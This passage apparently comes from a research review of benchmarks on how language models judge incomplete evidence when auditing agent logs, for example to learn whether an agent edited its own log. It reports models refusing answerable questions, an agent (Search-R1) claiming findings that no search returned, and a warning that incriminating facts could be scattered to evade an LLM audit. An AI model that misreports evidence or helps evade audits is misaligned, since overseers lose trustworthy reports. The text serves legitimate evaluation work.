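Stating the rule helped all three models, and reasoning about it helped them further, but mostly where the text stated whether the evidence was complete. With the rule and reasoning, the models got both members right in 95% to 100% of the pairs that compared explicitly complete and explicitly partial evidence, but in only 6% to 15% of the implicit pairs. They could apply the rule, but they couldn't reliably tell from the type of source whether a list was complete.

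Reasoning raised Qwen's score by 9 percentage points on complete evidence, but lowered it by 4 points on implicitly partial evidence, 8 on adversarial partial evidence and 11 on scope mismatches. Its overall score rose because it stopped abstaining on complete records, while its over-closure rate barely changed.

Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its over-closure from 27% to 13% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 31%. Self-checking shifted Qwen further in the same direction. With Gemma, self-checking instead raised over-closure from 45% to 52%.

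Across the plain, rule, rule-and-reasoning and certificate prompts, the models recognised implicitly partial evidence in 0% to 28% of cases. Self-checking raised Qwen's figure to 58%, but Qwen also failed to answer "no" to 46% of the implicitly complete items. It had become more hesitant in general, and it answered both items correctly in only 14% of these pairs. A reviewer who considers a false all-clear much worse than extra checking might still accept this tradeoff, but would also have to check many complete records.

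### Where the judgments fail

The certificate has three fields: what the question is about, what the evidence covers and how completely, and a true-or-false judgment of whether the evidence covers the whole question. A program turns the judgment into "no" or "unknown". For every wrong answer, a script compared the fields with the correct values and recorded the first incorrect field.

| First wrong field | Qwen (858 errors) | Haiku (606 errors) | Gemma (1,438 errors) |
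|---|---|---|---|
| Query scope | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| Evidence scope and completeness | 50% | 45% | 72% |
| Final judgment | 26% | 31% | 1% |

The most common first mistake was misdescribing the evidence, for instance by treating a digest as a full list. Gemma hardly ever described both scopes correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. This suggests that a model would do better if the software supplying the evidence also stated what the evidence covered.

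The fields record what a model writes, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. The analysis also leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't show how often a model reached the right conclusion after misdescribing the evidence. Filling in a certificate didn't always help. Gemma's over-closure was 56% with the certificate and 45% with the rule alone. Asking for reasoning before the certificate lowered Haiku's score on adversarial partial evidence by 37 percentage points and Qwen's by 30, but raised Gemma's by 20.

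### Real documents

With the rule prompt, two models failed in opposite ways on the real conference proceedings. Qwen answered "unknown" to every item, even those with a complete index, so its under-closure was 100%, compared with 13% on the synthetic pairs. Gemma answered "no" to nearly every item. A reviewer can't assume that error rates from one kind of record will hold for another.

With reasoning added, all three models did well on complete indexes and on indexes that covered only one of the two collections in the question. They still had trouble when the list contained only some of the titles from both collections. Qwen recognised that the list was incomplete in 67% of cases, Haiku in 28% and Gemma in 3%. The drug labels were easier, where the summary page is explicitly marked as incomplete. With the same prompt, the models correctly answered "unknown" in 85% to 100% of those cases.

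CROWN-QA tested only these three models, so it doesn't show how larger ones would do. Its synthetic items are short (the MLConf pair lists three titles), so they don't test whether a model misses facts because the text is long. The models were also given the evidence, usually with some indication of its source. A model that searches a log has to find the evidence itself and keep track of which files it opened and which queries failed.

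### Naming the defect in the evidence

RefusalBench, by Muhamed and colleagues, requires a model to refuse with the right code. It covers more than 30 models, some of them much larger. The runs date from June and July 2025, so newer models may do better. The benchmark tests whether models can tell one kind of insufficient evidence from another, but it never tests a justified "no".

Its single-passage version starts from 100 questions that all the leading models tested had answered correctly. Four language models then rewrote the questions or passages using 176 recipes for introducing a defect, and only items that all four approved were kept. Some changes were deliberately mild enough that the model being tested should still answer. A human expert accepted 93% of a sample of these items. A second version gives the model ten passages per question, some of them irrelevant, and the expert accepted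 88% of its items.

Claude Sonnet 4, the best model on single passages, refused with the right code in 73% of the cases that called for a refusal. With ten passages, its rate fell to 36%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47%. Claude Sonnet 4 had helped to write and approve the items, which may have favoured it.

Models often used "missing information" as a catch-all. The prompt told them to choose that code only if no more specific one applied, yet that code made up a quarter of all predictions on single passages. GPT-4o correctly identified 98% of missing-information cases but less than 52% of cases for every other defect. A model that gave this code every time would score 100% on missing information without being able to tell the defects apart.

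Among the defects in RefusalBench, granularity mismatch is the closest to partial coverage. In its example, the question is about the average salary at a company with fifty employees, but the passage gives only two salaries. No model identified more than 31% of these defects on single passages, and models often reported them as missing information.

That is a milder failure than over-closure, because the model still refuses to answer. But the reviewer's next step depends on why the model can't answer. If it has read only 20 of 1,000 transcripts, the reviewer should have it read the rest. If it has read all of them and the log doesn't record the kind of action in question, the reviewer needs a different source.

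RefusalBench also found a trade-off similar to the one between over-closure and under-closure. Unlike the overcautious GPT-4o, OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly refused only 18% of answerable questions, but it answered 22% of the questions it should have refused. Across models tested on single passages, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 use up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training had a larger effect on one open model with 7 billion parameters. Further training on preferred and rejected replies more than tripled its refusal accuracy, although it remained low.

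Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. Every model chose the highest level, 90% to 100%, for at least 73% of its replies. When Claude Sonnet 4, the best calibrated model, chose that level, it was right only 68.5% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for refusals (0.23 to 0.52, depending on the model) than for answers (0.41 to 0.58), but still large enough to make a confident refusal hard to interpret.

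### Removing one piece of evidence

In March 2026, Majmudar and Filatova tried their translation puzzles on the newer and larger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, followed by new sentences to translate. The examples are meant to contain everything a solver needs.

To predict the harm from deleting an example before any model sees the puzzle, they define a Question Damage Score for each example j:

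D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Deleting that example removes a word needed to answer two questions. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles have at least one example that can't be deleted without affecting a question. The other seven contain enough repetition that any one example can be deleted without this effect.

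Each model was given the original puzzle, a version without a randomly chosen example, and a version without the highest-scoring example. It was instructed to write "N/A" for any question it could not solve from the examples. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained or gave no output on 2, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. Claude's new abstentions were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so most were not a response to losing the highest-scoring example. GPT-5.4 had no new abstentions, and Gemini had two.

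These counts are of whole puzzles, but a deletion usually damages only some of a puzzle's questions, so they don't show how often a model wrote "N/A" for the specific question that had lost its evidence. Average scores also understate the damage, because most of the questions they include are undamaged. After targeted deletion, Gemini's average fell from 73% to 66%, and the drops for the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance.

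In a separate test, each model saw the original puzzle and its answers alongside the altered puzzle, and judged whether the answers were still valid. Gemini recognised 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles as unsolvable, Claude recognised 28, and GPT-5.4 recognised 23. The models could therefore often detect the loss when they had both versions to compare, but a model that searches an incomplete log has no complete version.

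Gemini also did at least as well as before on altered versions of 21 puzzles that it had judged unsolvable. Its score rose on seven of these puzzles, in one case from 70% to 90%. Majmudar and Filatova find this hard to explain if the model worked only from the examples. But with a single run per version, the result could be due to chance, and an unchanged average doesn't prove that the model answered the damaged question correctly.

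In the clearest cases, the Estonian, Welsh and Swedish puzzles, Gemini judged the versions with targeted deletions unsolvable but answered every question in them correctly. It had probably learned these languages in training. When the researchers removed all the examples from every puzzle, Gemini still scored 27% on average and never abstained. If it could answer from its training, it was unlikely to detect missing evidence, even though the prompt told it to use only the text provided.

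The damage score is approximate. It treats any string of letters between spaces as a word, so it may count a word as lost even when a solver could rebuild it from parts of other words. Some of the correct answers may therefore have come from sound inference rather than outside knowledge. The score also misses deletions that remove the only evidence for a rule about word order or agreement.

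## Planted-fact tests of false "not found" answers in long contexts

A model searching a long log can overlook something that is there, and the reviewer needs to know how often this happens. CROWN-QA does not measure this, because what the model was asked about was never in the text. Researchers measure it by inserting a fact into a long text and asking a model about it. Because they know the fact is there, a "not found" reply is always a false negative. Many papers call the planted fact a needle and the surrounding text a haystack.

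### Why the test needs questions with no planted answer

Suppose a researcher edits one of 1,000 transcripts to add a step where an agent deletes lines from its log, then asks a model which agent did this. Repeating this with many such steps gives an estimate of the model's recall. Recall alone doesn't show how reliable a "not found" reply is, because that also depends on how often the model replies "not found" when there is nothing to find.

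A test of "not found" answers needs questions about both planted facts and facts that are absent from the text. Two models might both reply "not found" to 10% of the questions about planted facts. If the first also gives that reply to every question about an absent fact, its "not found" divides the odds that the fact is present by ten. If the second gives it to only 10% of the questions about absent facts and invents answers to the rest, its "not found" is no evidence either way. A test with only planted facts would give both models the same score, and a test with only absent facts would give a perfect score to a model that always replies "not found".

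A model can also fail on a planted fact by giving a wrong answer, such as naming the wrong agent. This lowers its recall but isn't a false "not found". Unless a test counts the two errors separately, its miss rate is only an upper limit on the rate of false "not found" answers.

The planted fact should be something the model can't know from training, and it shouldn't stand out. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* argues that tests are poor stand-ins for real tasks when their planted facts have no meaningful connection with the surrounding text. An edited command in a log sits among thousands of similar commands, so a model may find it harder to spot than an odd sentence in a novel.

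### Telling a model not to make things up

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted invented facts about fictional characters in Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels that runs to about two million tokens. They condensed the novels to the lengths they needed. Each quiz had 30 questions, apparently ten of each of three kinds:

- **Extraction:** a planted sentence states the answer.
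- **Inference:** the answer follows from one or more planted facts.
- **Faithfulness:** the text contains no answer, and the model should not invent one.

In the main experiment, all the planted facts were in a single paragraph. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tried ten text lengths, up to each model's limit, and ten positions for the paragraph, and ran every combination with two prompts. In the standard prompt, they told the model that if the story did not state an answer, it should give the most logical one it could infer directly from the text. In the second prompt, they added that if the information was neither stated nor implied, the model should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story", and ended the rule with "Don't make it up."

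These are the scores at each model's full context length. Each cell gives the score with the standard prompt, then the score with the added instruction.

| Model | Limit in tokens | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 99% / 97% | 98% / 99% | 86% / 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% / 72% | 88% / 68% | 73% / 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% / 67% | 48% / 48% | 78% / 77% |
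| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99% / 97% | 92% / 94% | 84% / 87% |

The instruction made a large difference only to ChatGPT-5-mini, which lost 17 points on extraction and gained 17 on faithfulness. These changes cancel out if we weight the two scores equally, but a reviewer who worries more about missed edits than false alarms would be better off without the instruction.

Averaged over all lengths, the instruction lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's extraction score from 96% to 90% and raised its faithfulness from 74% to 90%. Extraction fell mostly on texts that filled more than 60% of the model's context window and had the planted paragraph in the middle or later. A developer who tested the instruction on short documents would therefore see mostly its benefits.

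Such an instruction had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. At full length, the model still answered 23% of the questions that had no answer in the text, and it missed about a third of the planted facts with either prompt.

We can use these scores to estimate how much a "Not mentioned" reply at full length lowers the odds that the fact is present. If every extraction error under the second prompt were a false "Not mentioned", ChatGPT-5-mini would give that reply to 28% of the questions with a planted answer and 90% of those without one, so the reply would divide the odds by about 3.2. The figure is 2.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 29 for Gemini and DeepSeek. Some of the errors were probably wrong answers instead, which would make the true figures higher. The estimates for Gemini and DeepSeek are also rough, because each rests on only three errors in 100 answers.

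Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call high faithfulness scores that come from constant refusal "Faithfulness Masking". ChatGPT-5-mini's best faithfulness scores came at the same lengths and positions as its worst extraction scores. Those faithfulness scores probably reflect frequent refusal more than an ability to tell that an answer was missing.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the instruction caused the refusals. The second prompt gave the model a ready-made reply for declining, which the standard prompt lacked, and also strictly prohibited any assumption. Offering the reply without the prohibition might reduce recall less. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili expect softer wording to recover some of the lost answers but also to produce more invented ones, though they didn't test it.

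GPT-5-mini graded all 26,160 answers, including those of ChatGPT-5-mini. A person checked 60 of the grades and agreed with 59. All four models were inexpensive and meant for high-volume work, so larger models may do better.

### Spreading the facts through the text

In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili filled each context window completely and planted ten sentences in separate places, using nine patterns that included an even spread, a cluster in the middle and a concentration at both ends. The right-hand column below shows the published extraction scores, averaged here over the nine patterns, again with the standard prompt first.

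| Model | Facts in one paragraph | Facts in separate places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 99% / 97% | 81% / 81% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% / 72% | 72% / 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 67% | 34% / 31% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 99% / 97% | 98% / 89% |

Gemini missed about one in five facts when they were scattered, compared with one in a hundred when they shared a paragraph, although the paper describes it as robust to scattered facts. One explanation is that a model that notices the shared paragraph finds all ten answers at once. The instruction also lowered DeepSeek's score more when the facts were scattered, from 98% to 89%.

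Scores for single patterns vary far more. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini answered every extraction question correctly when the facts were evenly spread or near the two ends, but none when most of them were tightly clustered in the middle. Each score comes from a single ten-question quiz. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili compared a quiz with ten correct answers to one with ten failures, and calculated a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that chance would produce such a difference.

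That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but the other scores suggest that they weren't. ChatGPT-5-mini scored zero on extraction in four of its 18 quizzes. In all four it also scored zero on inference and 100% on faithfulness, as it would if it had answered "Not mentioned" to all 30 questions. A single refusal covering the whole quiz could therefore have produced all ten failures. The comparison also uses the two most extreme of the nine patterns. Running several quizzes per pattern, with different facts, would show whether the middle cluster causes the failure.

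These quizzes may show shared misses. If the reviewer's model sometimes refuses everything at once, ten scattered edits would not give it ten separate chances to notice an edit.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the failures to the difficulty of tracking scattered facts rather than to a weakness in the middle of the text. Claude Haiku 4.5's results support this explanation, since with the standard prompt it found only 40% of the facts when they were near the two ends. ChatGPT-5-mini's results fit less well, because it scored perfectly when the facts were evenly spread and worst when they were clustered in the middle.

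They also warn that someone could scatter incriminating information through a document to get it past an audit by a language model. They recommend splitting long documents into smaller parts before the model reads them, but they test neither the attack nor this defence.

### Refusals as the text grows

Eliav (2026) separated invented answers from refusals in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. His test, VeyraBench, uses a reference work that describes 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated it from templates, so no model could have seen the facts in training. Many entries have similar attributes and are easy to confuse, so in this respect the text resembles a log more closely than a novel would.

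Eliav gave five models up to six lengths of this text, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, in four layouts such as plain text and tables. He asked three kinds of question:

- **Recall:** for example, the name of the star in the Flasb system.
- **False premise:** for example, whether it is right that the star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometres wide, when the text gives 412.
- **Absent fact:** an attribute that the text never gives for that entry.

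No model invented an answer to an absent-fact question in 5,760 attempts. These attempts covered only 120 different questions, 20 at each of the six lengths, because Eliav put each question to several models, in four layouts, three times each. If we count each question once, zero inventions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5% on other questions of the same kind.

The models also rarely agreed with false premises, at no more than 8.3% in any condition. Instead, they increasingly refused to answer, although the text contained the correct figure. This table gives the refusal rate on false-premise questions.

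| Model | 2k | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

The questions differ between lengths, which may explain some of the fluctuation in the results. Eliav therefore also asked the same 20 questions at every length, and reports that refusals still rose.

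In the 64,000-token column, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 70% of the false-premise questions, but every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly. Haiku could evidently find facts of this kind, but it often declined when asked to confirm a claim instead of looking something up. The refusal rate for one form of question is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another. A reviewer who asks "Is it right that no agent edited its log?" may get a different result from one who asks "Which agents edited their logs?"

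Recall fell on longer texts, partly because of refusals. With 512,000 tokens in the markdown layout (headings and bullet points), Sonnet 5 answered 67% of the recall questions correctly. In three quarters of its errors, it said there was not enough information, so about 25% of all its replies were false refusals. Layout can affect recall as much as length does, though no layout was best for every model. With 128,000 tokens, Haiku answered 38% of the recall questions correctly in plain text and 82% to 87% in the other three layouts.

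### Verified absence or reflex refusal

Eliav points out in a footnote that the models could have avoided inventing answers either by checking each entry and finding the attribute missing or by declining without checking, and the score would be the same. He thinks the high refusal rates show that the models sometimes declined without checking, at least in the longest texts.

At 64,000 tokens, the models declined all the absent-fact questions and missed at most about 2% of the facts that were present, as measured by the recall questions. A "not found" reply to a question of this kind therefore divides the odds that the fact is present by about 50 or more. With 512,000 tokens of markdown, Sonnet 5 still declined all the absent-fact questions but missed 25% of the facts that were present, so the same reply divides the odds by only four. Its score for not inventing answers doesn't reflect this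 difference, because it is perfect at both lengths.

This comparison measures how informative a refusal is on average, but it doesn't show that the model checked the entry in any particular case. To show that, the test would have to ask the model to copy out the entry so that a person or program could confirm the attribute was missing.

### Why the two studies differ on invented answers

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found invented answers from every model they tested, while Eliav found none. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. At its full context length, Haiku 4.5 failed 22% to 23% of the faithfulness questions about Balzac's characters.

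The standard prompt in the Balzac study encouraged models to infer an answer, which may explain some of the difference. But Haiku did no better when instructed not to make anything up. Eliav's paper doesn't include the prompt for his questions, so we can't compare the wording.

The questions may matter more. A model can infer something plausible about a character from the rest of a novel, but it has little basis for guessing a missing attribute of an invented guild in a list. In the Balzac study, faithfulness also barely changed with length for most models. Gemini, for instance, averaged 86.5% over all lengths and 86% at its limit. This could happen if Gemini regularly inferred answers to one or two of the ten questions, regardless of the text's length.

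Eliav also asked questions one at a time, while Ebrahimzadeh and Salili asked 30 together. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's grader gave a score of zero to any answer that was missing or didn't match the answer key, so some faithfulness failures may not have been inventions. Nobody has yet tested the same model on the same absent-fact questions under both procedures. Eliav's result of zero may not apply to agent logs, because they contain many events that almost fit the reviewer's question.

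### Near matches

Near matches can also lead to a false "not found". Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models on long texts in *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the search company Chroma. In one experiment, they planted a sentence giving the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate. They added up to four similar sentences, such as one about advice from a college professor. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to give a "not found" answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

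The same caution appeared with chat histories of about 113,000 tokens. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates "are not provided in the chat history". The history did contain the dates, which were six days apart.

Hong and colleagues also gave the models short versions of these histories, about 300 tokens each, that contained only the relevant parts. All the model families did better on the short versions, and for the Claude models much of the gap came from abstentions on the long ones. A question that a model answers correctly from the short version can't be too hard or too vague. If the model replies "not provided" to the long version, the extra text must have caused the failure, unless the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

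### Noticing that something is missing

The tests so far measure whether a model can find what is in a text. A reviewer may also need to know whether a model would notice that someone had removed entries from a log. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of this task by giving models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, then asking for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

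The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were actually missing, so copying out the whole original doesn't earn a high score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 14 models, at 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%, both using extra reasoning. No model scored above 40% on code changes. A short conventional program could solve the whole test by comparing the documents line by line.

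For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into poems and code and asked three of the models to identify them. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. Some of the difference may come from how conspicuous the inserted lines were, since a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in computer code more than an ordinary line of code would.

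Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism most current language models use to draw on earlier text. When a model generates a word, it compares a query (a list of numbers representing the information needed) with a key for each earlier piece of text, and gives more weight to the pieces whose keys match. A deleted line has no key in the edited copy, so the model has nothing there to match.

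One test of this marked each deletion with the words "missing line". The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extra reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

The improvement is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't establish it. A marker also shows where each deletion is and how many there are, so the model no longer has to compare both documents in full. That would help any searcher, whatever its internal mechanism. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 52.1% with every gap marked, so locating the gaps can't have been its only difficulty.

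Newer results are also evidence against a fixed limit on detecting deletions. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a proposal for describing AI tests so that others can rerun them, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. Code changes remained difficult, with the model scoring 44.7% with the original prompt, which directed it to the changed lines, and 23.4% with a more general one. If attention made deletions inherently hard to see, we would expect the poems to remain difficult too. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked only the original 14 models.

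AbsenceBench is easier than the reviewer's task in one important way, because the model sees the original. Two August 2026 studies of medical notes come closer to real use. They concern software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note, and they test whether a second model can spot what the note left out. The second model can read the transcript, but it has no complete note to compare it with.

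*One note in three* (2026) reports scores on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing. No rewording of the instructions helped when models used the amount of reasoning normal for such checks. A stricter procedure, which listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one, caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. When this procedure finds nothing wrong, the odds that something is missing fall by a factor of only 1.3.

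*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion study, includes a note whose conclusion still referred to an examination finding that the researchers had deleted. None of the study's checks flagged the missing finding. A log could contain a similar clue, such as a later step that refers to a deleted entry. Markers wouldn't help in either case, because someone would have to know where the gap was before marking it.

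### Which causes of false negatives the tests can separate

Moving the same planted facts around a text isolates the effect of position. In the Balzac study, Gemini and DeepSeek did about equally well wherever the planted paragraph was. ChatGPT-5-mini's extraction score dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through, and Claude Haiku 4.5's inference score fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the text. Hong and colleagues tried 11 positions and found no notable effect on their version of the task. Position therefore affects some models on some tasks, so a reviewer would have to test for it with the model and kind of log in question.

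Running the same quiz with two prompts isolates the effect of an instruction. The effect of dispersion is harder to isolate by comparing facts in one paragraph with facts in separate places, because scattering the facts also changes their positions. The nine patterns were meant to separate the effects of dispersion and position, but one quiz per pattern and prompt is too few to do so.

The effect of being near the context limit is harder to separate from the effect of length. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to its limit and refused 90% of the false-premise questions, while Claude Sonnet 5 was well below its limit and refused 22%. But Haiku is also a smaller model. DeepSeek still found 97% to 99% of the facts in a single paragraph at its limit, so a nearly full context window doesn't always cause misses.

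Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both accept up to a million tokens, yet with about 512,000, Sonnet 5 refused 79% of the false-premise questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 25%. Eliav suggests that Sonnet 5 was closer to its "effective" ceiling. The only evidence for that ceiling is the poor performance it is supposed to explain, so the idea can't predict where another model will start to fail.

None of these comparisons shows whether a model failed to find a fact or found it but did not report it. Splitting the log into smaller parts could help a model that missed the passage, while a different question or instruction might be enough for one that found it but was too cautious to use it. A reviewer could distinguish the two cases by asking about the same fact twice, first as a claim to confirm and then as a request to quote the relevant passage. If the model refuses to confirm the claim but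 can quote the passage, it has not overlooked the fact.

The tests also don't establish how well models find events they have to interpret. A sentence such as "The star is 412 thousand kilometres wide" answers a question directly, but a shell command that overwrites a file answers the reviewer's question only if the model works out that the file is the agent's own log. The inference questions come closest to testing this. At its limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 68% of the extraction questions right with the standard prompt but only 48% of the inference questions, so recall measured on directly stated facts could overestimate recall on a log.

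## Deleted-evidence tests of search agents

When a log is too long for one context window, the reviewer's model can rely on retrieval. Researchers call the model a search agent if it writes its own queries and decides after each result whether to search again or answer. Most search tools return the passages that best match the query, even if none contains the answer, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested how agents respond to such results and what changes when the tool reports that it found nothing.

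### Removing the answer from the collection

To ensure that answers could not be found, Chandradevan and colleagues took questions whose answers were in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and hid the passages containing those answers from the search tool. Each agent attempted every question twice, once with the full collection and once with those passages hidden.

Copies of the answer may survive elsewhere, so for each question the tool hid every passage of the articles that contained the answer, about 30 in all, and any other passage that included the answer's wording. A question qualified only if the search tool could find the answer in the full collection and none of the 50 best remaining passages contained it after the articles were removed. These and other rules left 257 of 2,837 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 783 of 5,918 from HotpotQA,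 which requires combining facts from different articles. The study used all 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA. A check of all 266,969 passages that the tool showed after deletions found none with the answer. The tool also returned as many passages as before, so a shorter list couldn't reveal the deletion.

The deleted answers still exist in the world, so the right reply is "unknown", never "no". The researchers also excluded yes/no questions. Their test can therefore show whether an agent guesses when it should abstain, but not whether it reports a failed search as a negative finding, such as "no agent edited its log".

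### Replacing poor results with a miss message

In some runs, the tool responded to a search with one of five messages:

- **Bare code:** a short code for a null result.
- **Empty list:** a result list with nothing in it.
- **Explanation:** the code, plus a statement that the tool found no reliable results and that the index may lack the information.
- **Directive:** the explanation, plus a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown".
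- **Soft warning:** the usual passages, with a note that they may be irrelevant.

In the main experiment, the message appeared on every search after a deletion and never when the collection was complete. This isolates the agent's reaction to the message, though no real tool could detect its misses so reliably. Agents could search up to eight times, and all but one were told to answer "unknown" if they could not answer the question.

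This table shows how often six of the seven agents abstained after a deletion, averaged over the two question sets. In the second column, the tool returned its usual passages, but the system prompt (the standing instructions) told the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess without evidence.

| Agent | Usual passages | Added instruction | Explanation | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
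| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | – | 1% | 5% |

With the explanation, average abstention rose from 23% to 97% for the two Qwen models and from 28% to 57% for Haiku. Wrong answers from these three agents fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku's 57% is an average of 80% on the HotpotQA questions and only 34% on those from Natural Questions.

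Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded more to the instruction than to the message. The seventh agent, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, took fewer of the tests. It also changed little on Natural Questions, where the explanation raised its abstention rate from 4.7% to 7.4%.

Search-R1 is a model with about 7 billion parameters, trained to use a search tool. After a miss message, it searched more, then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. In one run, after receiving only four miss messages, it wrote that it had "found out" that Laertes's father is Polonius.

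The wording of the message also affected how often the agents abstained. On average, the Qwen models and Haiku abstained about 79% of the time after either the bare code or the empty list, 84% after the explanation, and 92% after the directive. They abstained only 29% of the time with the soft warning, compared with 24% with the usual passages alone. With ordinary results, 65% of all the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, which may explain why a warning had so little effect while the passages were still in view.

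The directive works partly because it specifies which reply to give, so an agent may be following the instruction without having judged the evidence.

### Answers from memory

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered from what they had learned in training. After the explanatory message, they were right on 39% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted and wrong on about 43%. They abstained on 3% and gave no final answer to the rest. Slightly under half of their answers were therefore right, and a reader could not have told whether a given answer came from the collection. The true share may be a little higher, because the scoring matched words and sometimes marked a correct answer wrong.

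A model can't have memorised a private log in training, so we can infer that the reviewer's agent couldn't answer correctly from memory. Sonnet and Opus might then recognise that they know nothing about the log and abstain, much as Eliav's models declined to invent attributes for fictional guilds. But they might instead rely on a general expectation, such as that agents rarely edit their logs, and answer "no". Running the deletion test on private or invented records would help to show which is more likely.

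### Why the miss detector is the bottleneck

A real tool has to predict from its own results whether a search has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors, including these three:

- a statistical formula based on the search engine's matching scores
- a small model that rates how relevant each passage is to the query
- a language model that rejects passages unable to support an answer

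They set the first two so that at most 5% of answerable questions in a calibration sample would trigger a false miss message. They also tried the relevance model with a 10% limit. The language model had no such limit.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B with the explanatory message. Each cell gives the figure for Natural Questions, then for HotpotQA. A question counts as triggering a message if at least one of its searches did.

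| Detector | Deleted questions with a message | Answerable questions with a false message | Abstention on deleted questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% | 31.5% / 28.0% |
| Matching scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% | 31.1% / 28.3% |
| Relevance model, 5% limit | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% | 31.5% / 30.0% |
| Relevance model, 10% limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% | 30.7% / 29.7% |
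| Language model | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% | 30.4% / 27.0% |
| Perfect detector | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% | 31.5% / 28.0% |

Qwen3-8B abstains nearly every time the tool reports a miss, so most of its remaining wrong answers come from misses the tool failed to report. Its abstention rate rises almost in line with the detector's recall. The developer of a better detector could therefore predict from its recall how much it would help Qwen3-8B before connecting the two.

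The detector less clearly limits Haiku's abstention. On Natural Questions, even a perfect detector with the explanatory message produced only 34% abstention. A realistic detector that sent a message on 65% of the deleted questions raised Haiku's abstention from 16% to 20%. Haiku made about four searches per question in this set, so after a single miss message it usually had passages from other searches to draw on.

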